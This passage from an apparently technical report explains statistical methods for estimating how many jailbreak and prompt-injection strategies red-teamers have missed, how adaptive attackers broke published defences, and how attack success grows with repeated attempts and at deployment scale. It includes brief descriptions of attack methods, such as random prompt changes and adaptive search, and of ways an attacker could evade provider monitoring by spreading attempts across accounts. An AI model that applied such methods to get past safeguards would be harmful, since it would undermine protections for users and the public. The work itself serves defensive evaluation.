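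Sometimes the developer wants to know how much more testing would find. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much one *could* discover from how much one *will* discover in a given time. The distinction goes back to the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip might find. A standard extrapolation from the developer's counts predicts about eight new strategies in the next 500 successes, after which the missing mass would be about 0.8%. Ecologists usually advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

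### From software bugs to jailbreaks

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to software testing with fuzzers, which feed other programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make them fail. Böhme treats each input as an animal and each path it takes through the code as a species. The Good-Turing formula then estimates the probability that the next input takes a new path. If no input has caused an error so far, any remaining error must lie on a new path or in an untested part of an old one. Böhme argues that in this case the estimate also bounds the probability that the next input exposes an error.

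In one example, a fuzzer tested image-processing software for a week. It generated 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths, and Chao's estimator gave a total of 5,408. By the same method, the fuzzer had found about 78% of the paths after 12 hours and 98% after a day, so the other six days added little. Böhme stresses that such results cover only inputs this fuzzer can generate. If it never writes large files, the estimates don't apply to bugs that only a large file would trigger.

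*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from people testing unreleased software. A bug's frequency in these reports depends on how people use the software, which is what matters for a release, whereas its frequency in fuzzing depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs. Successful attacks likewise provide information about their source, whether that is an automated search or the users whose logs were examined.

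The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs, it was at least as high as the true missing mass in 53% of samples of 25 reports. A developer who wants 95% confidence should use the upper end of the interval, 5.3%, instead of the 3% estimate.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to situations that have appeared too few times to test properly. Its measure adds up the probability of every situation with fewer than a chosen number of examples. For the developer, strategies that have appeared at most once account for an estimated $(f_1+2f_2)/n$, or 7%, of future successes. Pal and colleagues report about 95% for both wrist-sensor data and hospital admissions, counting situations with fewer than five examples. They calculated this from observed frequencies, so it measures how thinly the data are spread and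 leaves out situations that never appeared.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Good-Turing or Chao estimate for jailbreaks. The nearest work is *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains a model to write varied attacks over several turns of conversation. It puts the successful attacks in random order 80 times and plots the average number of distinct strategies against the number of successes, which ecologists call a rarefaction curve. On three commercial models, its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as a rival, SEMA, for the same number of successes. This compares what the attackers found and doesn't estimate what they missed. But the curve's last step is exactly $f_1/n$, the chance that the final success in a random order uses a new strategy, so anyone with the strategy labels could calculate the estimate.

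*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) does something similar for software, using both estimators to decide whether a list of vulnerability categories is complete enough. The missing mass must be below 5%, and Chao's estimate must exceed the observed number of categories by less than one. The developer's 60 strategies would pass the first test and clearly fail the second.

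### Do successful attacks come from one stable source?

The formulas assume that each success is an independent draw and that the probabilities stay the same. Attack suites usually violate both assumptions. If an evaluator removes duplicates so that each strategy appears once, the estimated missing mass is 100%. If a red team writes two follow-ups to each success, no strategy appears only once and the estimate is 0%. The developer's own 20 variants are no use for this calculation either, because the developer decided how often each would appear. Evaluators need the raw record of successes to make the estimate.

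Testers may also be independent of one another even when individual attacks are not. Eriksson points out that butterfly species with similar habitats turn up together, so it is more plausible to treat the days of trapping as independent than the individual specimens. Suppose 50 testers produced the developer's 500 successes, and 25 of the strategies were each used by only one tester. The same derivation, with testers in place of successes, predicts that the next tester will bring an average of 25/50, or 0.5, new strategies. Applying the 3% to a typical tester's ten successes would predict at most 0.3.

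If the attacks come from several sources, the developer can estimate the probability that the next attempt from each source will reveal something new, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does. Suppose the 500 successes took 10,000 attempts, of which experts made 1,000 and an automated search made 9,000. If the experts found 8 of the 15 strategies that appeared once and the search found 7, the next expert attempt has about a 0.8% chance of revealing a new working strategy, and the next automated attempt has about a 0.08% chance. The developer should spend the next part of the budget on experts unless an expert attempt costs more than ten times as much as an automated one.

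Like weights taken from logs, the estimate also goes out of date once a fix pushes attackers toward other strategies.

### Where one strategy ends and another begins

Biologists mostly agree on what a species is. There is much less agreement about attack strategies. Damianakis and Psounis's *SoK* (2026), the source of AutoPI's taxonomy, calls the space of prompt injections unbounded but not structureless. An evaluator could count the taxonomy's 6 classes, 34 techniques or 131 sub-techniques. The taxonomy that Maple and colleagues use for jailbreaks has 4 families, 8 categories and 17 mechanisms. The developer's 500 successes might give these results at different levels of detail:

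| How reviewers sort the successes | Types found | Appear once | Appear twice | Missing mass | Estimated minimum number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad families | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 8 |
| Strategies | 60 | 15 | 10 | 3% | 71 |
| Sub-strategies | 150 | 70 | 35 | 14% | 220 |
| Exact wording | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 125,000 |

(The last row uses a version of Chao's formula for data in which nothing appears twice.) None of these results is wrong, but they measure different things. Merging types can only reduce the missing mass, because an unseen type may merge with one that has appeared. Pal and colleagues saw the same effect when they divided one set of sensor data into 14, 44 and then 78 situations, and their measure rose with each increase.

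A sensible rule for developers is to group two attacks under the same strategy if the same fix would probably stop both. Reviewers should agree on the rule before sorting, and two of them should sort some of the same attacks independently. They also need a category for attacks that fit no existing strategy. Without it, they will file new kinds of attack under the nearest existing strategy, and the list will look complete even if it isn't.

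Attacks that combine techniques also complicate the estimate. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed jailbreak attempts from a challenge with nine tasks and found that most used several techniques. If the developer counted every combination as a separate type, nearly every attack would look new. Böhme describes a version of the method in which one input can belong to several species. The developer can use it by recording each technique separately, as in the calculation for testers.

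### Rare strategies can do the most harm

The 3% is a share of successes, and the share of harm could be much larger. Suppose a success by a missing strategy does 40 times as much harm as one by a known strategy, perhaps because the missing strategy also works on requests about weapons. Missing strategies would then account for about 55% of the total harm. Pal and colleagues define a version of their measure that weights each situation by its risk, but the developer can't know the right weight for a strategy that nobody has seen.

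Unlike an orchid, a jailbreak may also be rare only because few people have thought of it. Once someone posts it online, anyone can copy it, and a strategy that made up one in 10,000 successful attacks could make up half of them by the next day. The 3% is therefore at best a forecast of what similar testers would find if they continued in the same way.

### Holding out whole attack families

The attack families that the developer held back from the suite test more directly how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. The developer must keep them out of the training data, the filters and the examples used to choose settings. Rebuilding the defence with a different family held out each time shows which weaknesses the other families fail to cover.

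To interpret the result, the developer needs two other versions of the model for comparison:

| Version | ASR of role-play attacks, one attempt per prompt |
|---|---|
| No new training | 28% |
| New training on every family except role-play | 19% |
| New training on every family | 6% |

Training on all the attack families lowers the success rate of role-play attacks from 28% to 6%, a drop of 22 percentage points. Training on every family except role-play lowers it to 19%, a drop of 9 points, so about 41% of the benefit transfers to role-play. Reporting only the 6% would exaggerate how well the model handles new kinds of attack, and the 19% doesn't show that the model improved unless the starting rate is reported too.

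This method doesn't require attacks to arrive with stable frequencies, but the held-out family must be about as unfamiliar to the model as a new attack, which is difficult to arrange. The model's original training data probably included descriptions of role-play jailbreaks, and role-play often appears inside attacks from other families. Both make the transfer look better than it would be for a new attack. The number of families is also small. If eight families have an average transfer of 40% with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average across similar families is about 19% to 61%, however many prompts each family contains.

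Published results suggest that transfer is partial and depends on the variety of the training data. Damianakis and Psounis review several of these results. In one study of prompt injection, researchers added automatically generated attacks, mostly from two templates, to a model's training data, and the ASR for an unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In a study of jailbreaks, resistance to unseen attacks improved when the same number of training examples covered more techniques. In work on HarmBench, training on attacks protected least against attacks unlike those in the training set.

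Anthropic has reported a similar gap in its own models. When it trained a model to recognise injected instructions in the results of software tools, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model against one family of attacks won't make it more vulnerable to others.

### Attacks aimed at the defence

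The attacks in a held-out family were still written without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until something works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection in this way. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

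Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: following gradients through the model, training an attacking model by reinforcement learning, having a language model repeatedly modify the most promising prompts, and running a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed and did not tightly limit computing power. They also checked the successes by hand to make sure the judge had not counted failed attacks as successful.

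| Defence | How it works | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
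| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) was as low as 1% for the defences in the first row and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. A developer who relied on those results would have thought the defences stopped almost all attacks.

On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The comparison favours the humans, because their figure counts a scenario as broken if anyone in a large crowd broke it, but it still shows that the search missed attacks that people could find. Automated attackers have improved since then, but *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models, predicts that people will still find kinds of attack that it did not consider.

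Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a determined attacker could break each of the 12 defences, and found that all of them could be broken. Their success rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in normal use. The search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which outsiders often can't see. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because the tests differed.

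More recent models can be much harder to break. The best result against Claude Haiku 5.5 in the AutoPI study was 6 successes in 97 scenarios, an ASR of 6.2% with a Wilson interval of 3% to 13%. Damianakis and Psounis contrast this with rates of 95% or more for several of the older defences, but note that the attackers and budgets differed.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested three defences that restrict what an AI agent can do, called Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. They replayed injections that had worked on an undefended model, without changing them, and between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked. The defences reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. Damianakis and Psounis rightly treat the attack success rates as lower bounds, because replaying old attacks is a static test and Meta-SecAlign's 2% had looked just as reassuring.

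### Why an adaptive search breaks the estimate

An attack's frequency in the developer's data is almost useless for judging how hard the attack is to find on purpose. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker makes five particular changes to a prompt, and a random edit has a 1% chance of making any given one. A source that makes all five edits at random will produce the attack once in ten billion tries. The attack will almost certainly be absent from the developer's sample, and a Good-Turing estimate near zero would be correct for that source. But if each change slightly improves the score, an attacker who keeps every improvement can make the changes one at a time, in about 500 tries.

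Böhme's experiments show a mild version of the problem. His fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and modifies them further. Ten minutes into one run, the extrapolation predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program after 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%. He attributes the difference to this adaptive sampling. Over longer runs the estimates were fairly accurate, because discoveries slowed down and the frequencies settled. The frequencies may not settle in a jailbreak search aimed at a specific defence, because the attacker can change the whole method as soon as progress stops.

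There is also a difference between an average and a worst case. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best available attack from family $c$. If the developer tests the families in a set $S$, and $C$ is the set of all families, then

$$\min_{c\in S}R_c \ \ge\ \min_{c\in C}R_c.$$

The result for the attack family that the model handles worst in the suite can therefore overstate the model's safety but not understate it. A sample of families can be used to estimate how the model does against the average family, but without further assumptions it puts no useful limit on how badly the model does against the worst one.

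### Limited attackers and monitoring

Many real attackers have less time, money and knowledge than Nasr and colleagues assumed. They copy a jailbreak from the internet, try it a few times and give up. Results on a fixed suite of known attacks are quite informative about how well a model resists these attackers. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are worth using because they block some unsophisticated attacks. A fixed suite is also the easiest way to compare two versions of a model.

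The cost of an attack matters too. Timm and colleagues estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. They prefer this to dividing their total spending by the number of jailbreaks they found, because an attacker needs only one and many could be minor variations on the same idea. A defence that raises this cost from $10 to $10,000 will stop many people, even though it can still be broken.

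Providers can also watch for attacks and close accounts. Damianakis and Psounis point out that each failed attempt risks detection and that a real attacker rarely knows the details of the system, so their results favour the attacker. If monitoring had an independent 1% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who needed 500 attempts would have less than a 1% chance of going unnoticed. However, the attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts or practise on a similar model that anyone can download.

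These replies justify using static results for claims about limited attackers, as long as the developer states the limits, but they don't justify treating a clean result as proof of safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) states that when red-teamers find no risks, this does not mean the risks are low. Problems often escape detection, especially if the testers have limited access or resources, and the results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use. The report describes continuous monitoring and several independent layers of defence as ways to reduce the harm when one safeguard fails.

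Monitoring can also supply data for the Good-Turing estimate. If the developer records the strategy behind each successful attack found in the logs, a rise in the number of strategies that appear only once is an early sign that users have found new ones. The estimate then describes real users rather than hired testers, but it covers only the kinds of successful attack that monitoring can detect.

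## Predicting failures under repeated attempts and at deployment scale

The new version complied with 28 of 400 plain requests (7%) when the developer sent each one once. A persistent user can send the same request a hundred times, and a popular service handles far more requests in a day than any test contains. The developer can't predict how many failures to expect in either case from the 7% rate alone.

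As the earlier best-of-49 example showed, the ASR after many attempts depends on how the success probability varies from request to request. For the developer's 7%, the possibilities include:

| Success probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% for every request | 7% | 52% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Moderate variation, Beta(0.7, 9.3) | 7% | 40% | 82% | 96% |
| Strong variation, Beta(0.07, 0.93) | 7% | 19% | 31% | 41% |
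| 100% for 7% of requests, 0% for the rest | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

One response per request can't distinguish these cases, because we'd expect about 28 successes in 400 in each of them. The developer needs several responses to each request. With 100 responses per request, the developer can calculate ASR@N for every N up to 100 by using the union curve formula with responses in place of variants. Going beyond 100 requires an assumption about the requests that haven't yet succeeded.

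*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences for the Gemma 2 model. Having the model check each request before answering stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the self-check had failed on 12 requests and the classifier on 10. The classifier let through far more attempts, but they were evidently concentrated on a few requests.

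### The power law in Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made random changes to the surface form of 159 HarmBench requests and tried up to 10,000 versions of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests on a single try. Its ASR under the attack was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. Across most models, and for images and audio as well as text, the results roughly followed a power law:

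$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b}.$$

When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so the formula implies that every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks this share by about the same factor.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result at 10,000 attempts (7,200 for images and audio). The average error was 4.6 percentage points. For models with a high final attack success rate, the forecasts were consistently too low.

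The power law is puzzling at first, because a single request doesn't follow one. Its chance of surviving $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the law to the hardest requests. After $N$ attempts, nearly all requests with a success probability well above $1/N$ have succeeded, so the survivors are mostly those with a probability below about $1/N$. If the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share of requests below $1/N$ is proportional to

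$$\int_0^{1/N}p^{b-1}\,dp = \frac{N^{-b}}{b}.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of tail. Llama 3 8B, one of the models Hughes and colleagues tested, lacked such a tail. Every request to it succeeded within the attempts allowed, and its ASR rose faster than a power law.

### SABER

A forecast therefore needs a good estimate of the distribution near zero. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call their method SABER. It assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$. If a request succeeds in $k$ of $n$ attempts, the probability of that result is

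$$\Pr(k) = \binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\,n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the beta-binomial distribution. SABER multiplies these probabilities over all the requests and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the product largest. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over the fitted distribution then gives the share of requests that survive $N$ attempts:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

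where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. This is a power law with exponent $\alpha$. Dividing the formula for $N$ attempts by the one for $n$ attempts removes $\beta$ and leaves the version that worked best in most tests, called the anchored estimator:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the developer measures an ASR of 60% after 100 attempts and estimates $\alpha$ at 0.3. The forecast ASR is $1-0.4\times 0.1^{0.3}$, or about 80%, after 1,000 attempts and about 90% after 10,000, because each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of cases in which every attempt fails.

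Feng, Liu and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they collected 10,000 attempts per request, then used SABER to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts from a random 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability. The naive method does badly because it assigns a probability of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, so its forecast for 1,000 attempts can never exceed the ASR observed at 100.

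SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to 6 percentage points. The test also covers only a tenfold extrapolation, and the true attack success rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97% in half of the combinations.

The ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the ADV-LLM attack had a higher single-attempt ASR than random text changes, but the text changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, ASR was 93% for the text changes and 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted exponent was 0.37 for the text changes and 0.16 for ADV-LLM. The formula used by Feng, Liu and colleagues implies that risk grows faster with a larger exponent, because the surviving share shrinks faster, although they remark at one point that a small exponent means rapidly growing risk.

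### How uncertain a forecast is

To get an interval for the anchored forecast, SABER puts the ends of an ordinary interval for $\alpha$ into the formula:

$$1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha \,\pm\, 1.96\,\text{SE}(\hat\alpha)}.$$

If the standard error of the developer's exponent is 0.03, the 80% forecast has an interval of 77% to 82%. This is too narrow for a claim about similar requests, because the formula treats the measured 60% as exact. With 400 requests, that figure has an interval of about 55% to 65%, which shifts the forecast by another 2.4 points either way. The two errors tend to shift the forecast in the same direction, since a sample with too few hard requests raises both the measured ASR and the exponent. A cluster bootstrap accounts for both errors if it repeats the entire calculation on each resample.

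We can also solve the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR. In the example, reaching 95% takes about 100,000 attempts, but the same interval for the exponent, 0.24 to 0.36, gives a range of about 32,000 to 580,000. A forecast of the ASR can therefore be fairly precise even when the forecast of the number of attempts an attacker needs is too imprecise to be of much use.

Testing more requests improves the estimate of the exponent more than making many attempts at each. In a simulation by Feng, Liu and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the standard error of the exponent was smallest with about 1,000 requests and ten attempts per request. A developer limited to 400 requests should use all of them and divide the available attempts among them.

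### The shape of the tail

SABER's beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations. Passing is weak support, because 159 requests with 100 attempts each provide little information about success probabilities far below 1%, which determine the forecast.

*Escaping Alignment* tested the tail directly by making 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. For one small Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, whereas under a power law it would be constant. The paper proposes a distribution with a thinner tail, close to log-normal, in which very hard requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies. When fitted to at most 100 variations of each request, this distribution predicted the share of requests on which much longer attacks still failed to within a factor of about 1.2. The beta fit was off by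 a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 2 on another. A thinner tail might also explain why SABER's forecasts were usually too low. All this evidence comes from open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of it from an attack that adds noise inside the model.

Part of the curve's shape comes from the fixed test set. A set of 400 requests has a hardest one, and once there are enough attempts for even that request to succeed, the surviving share falls exponentially. The curve for the wider population keeps falling more slowly because that population includes harder requests. *Escaping Alignment* attributes the exponential drop in its data to this effect. A developer who extrapolates from the end of a measured curve could therefore predict far too few surviving requests in the wider population.

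Other studies fit different curves. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* relates attack success to the attacker's computing power using a saturating exponential, a curve that levels off. Curves with quite different limits can look alike over the range an evaluator has measured.

The most important difference is whether some requests have a success probability of exactly zero. This is possible if a filter always blocks the prompt, or if the software never samples the unlikely tokens that a harmful answer would need. If a share $\pi$ of requests is unbreakable, SABER's formula becomes

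$$\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\pi)\left[1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}\right],$$

which levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of approaching 100%. In the developer's example, 160 of the 400 requests survived 100 attempts. If all 160 are unbreakable, the ASR at 1,000 will still be 60%, not 80%. The data can't rule this out for any particular request, because no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a probability of zero or of 2%.

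### False alarms that look like a tail

Judge errors can make a request that never succeeds look like one that rarely does. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, with independent errors, and the model never complies with those 160 requests. After 100 attempts at each, about 15 of them will have been flagged, nearly always just once. Those 15 have an observed success rate of about 1%, and a beta-binomial fit implies that others are only slightly harder. After 1,000 attempts, about 101 of the 160 will have been flagged, which appears to confirm the forecast of a rising ASR.

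*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that if even the safest request has some minimum chance of success on each attempt, the share of requests with no success after $N$ attempts eventually falls as $N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$, where $\mu$ depends on that minimum and $\nu$ on how many requests are close to it. The paper uses the exponential term to describe strong attacks, but a constant false positive rate would have the same effect.

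An accurate forecast is therefore no evidence that the judge is right. In *Escaping Alignment*, the extrapolation worked about equally well with the HarmBench classifier and with a second judge that flagged about 15 times as many responses from the same set. Human reviewers agreed with only 14% of the second judge's flags in a sample they checked, so most of the failures predicted for that judge were false alarms.

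Checking flags by hand prevents this, but it can introduce the opposite error if each run stops at the first flag. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged response and reclassified the false alarms as failed attacks. The requests behind those false alarms never got their remaining attempts, so the curves for some models flattened too early. The developer should continue each run until a person has confirmed a success, and should pay particular attention to requests with only one or two flags.

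### Attempts that aren't independent

All these formulas assume that each attempt is a new draw with the same chance of success. Zhang, Liu and colleagues discovered that their experiment had violated this assumption because they had sent an identical prompt 100 times at temperature zero, so the 100 responses were essentially one attempt repeated. They raised the temperature and reran everything. As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. The median ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in their corrected main results. A low ratio isn't always a sign of a mistake, because a filter may return the same refusal every time it blocks a prompt.

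An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the curve predicts. *Escaping Alignment* excludes attacks that revise a prompt step by step, and SABER assumes that earlier failures don't change later attempts.

A provider that closes accounts makes success less likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each failure has a probability $d$ of ending the attack, the chance of ever succeeding is

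$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}.$$

An attacker whose request has a 0.1% chance of working per attempt, and who faces a 1% risk of a ban after each failure, has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 63%. None of the experiments described here included bans, so their forecasts apply most directly to models that people can download or to attackers with many accounts.

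### From a small test to deployment scale

At deployment, failures can come from millions of people sending different requests once each, as well as from repeated attempts at one request. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the expected number of harmful responses is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour this rare could occur thousands of times a day at the scale of today's services.

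In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures at deployment scale from a few hundred or thousand test queries. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Even when no response in the test is harmful, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others. They use the highest ones to predict how quickly the risk grows as more queries arrive.

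The method converts each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high:

$$\ln\Pr(\text{score}>\psi) \approx a\psi+b.$$

Extending the line gives the score expected for the riskiest query in 10,000 or 100,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, justifies the straight line for many distributions if the scores are far enough into the tail.

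For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The corresponding values of $-\ln p$ are 9.2 and 6.9, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75. If this pattern continues, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 0.6% among 10,000 queries, 2% among 100,000 and 5% among a million.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a log-normal distribution to all the queries, instead of using only the top ten, gave a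 larger average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the top-ten method.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets a single response:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^n(1-p_i).$$

With 1,000 test queries, the average error was a factor of about 20. The chance that at least one query would succeed could be high even when no individual query was likely to.

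Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass, so they left out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test used sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 75% of its forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries and that attackers don't adapt. It also depends heavily on the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

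### Measuring very low probabilities

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to get by sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 responses to each of 313 plain harmful requests. The table compares the share of requests with a harmful response under greedy decoding with the share that had at least one in 10,000 samples:

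| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama and Phi-4 have similar values in the first column and very different values in the second. Some of the second column may be judge error, since a judge with a false positive rate of only 0.01% would mark 63% of fully refused requests as harmful. The rate must have been lower for Olmo, whose total was 17.9%. If the judge's errors were independent and equally likely for every request, its false positive rate on Olmo was at most about 0.002%. Its rate on Llama's refusals could be different.

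Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make a less safe version, sample responses from that version, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if response $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely in the altered model counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000.

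The method requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates can be misleadingly low if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful response that the original would. Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples but excluded requests for which no sampled response was harmful. The check therefore provides little support for their smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

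Other methods do not use the altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* samples from the original model and devotes more computation to promising partial responses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly proposes edits to a response and accepts or rejects them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A red team's successful prompt shows that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it.

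Even an exact probability applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A developer who wants to forecast failures among real users therefore needs to sample wordings as well as responses.

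Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request must have had paraphrases in both sets. The result therefore supports forecasts for new paraphrases of requests already tested more than forecasts for new kinds of request.

### When to extrapolate and when to measure

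For 1,000 attempts, measuring is often affordable. The developer has already spent 40,000 responses on 100 attempts at each of 400 requests, and the 240 requests with a confirmed success need no more. The developer can pick 40 of the other 160 at random and give each up to 900 further attempts, which takes at most 36,000 responses. If 20 of the 40 succeed, the estimated ASR at 1,000 is

$$60\% + 40\%\times\tfrac{20}{40} = 80\%.$$

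The standard error for these 400 requests is about 3 points. This test uses no more resources than the original and requires no assumption about the tail. It also shows whether SABER's forecast was right. If it was, the developer has some basis for using the same curve at 10,000 attempts.

Extrapolation is more useful when measurement would cost too much, or when the developer needs a quick ranking of attacks to investigate. A tenfold extrapolation is reasonably well supported if the requests, attack, judge and settings stay the same. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the developer should fit at least two tail shapes, including one that assumes some requests can never be broken, and report the range of forecasts.

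Developers can't test billions of queries before a release, so they have to extrapolate to make claims about deployment. A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 or 50 is too inaccurate to predict the number of harmful responses, but it can still distinguish a failure likely to happen every day from one likely to happen once in a century. After release, the developer can compare the forecast with the failures found by monitoring and refit the tail using real queries.

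## Reporting the results and using them in a decision

The developer has rates, intervals and forecasts, but to decide whether to release the new version, it also needs a limit on the failure rate. It can't get this limit from the test results, because the limit depends on how much harm a failure does and how often people will try to cause one.

### Setting a tolerable failure rate

Suppose people will make $D$ harmful requests of a certain kind each year, each compliant answer has a probability $h$ of leading to a serious incident, and the developer will tolerate $T$ incidents a year on average. The highest tolerable failure rate is then

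$$L = \frac{T}{D\,h}.$$

Two kinds of request can have very different limits:

| | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a compliant answer leads to a serious incident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerated incidents | 10 a year | 1 a century |
| Highest tolerable failure rate | 10% | 0.1% |

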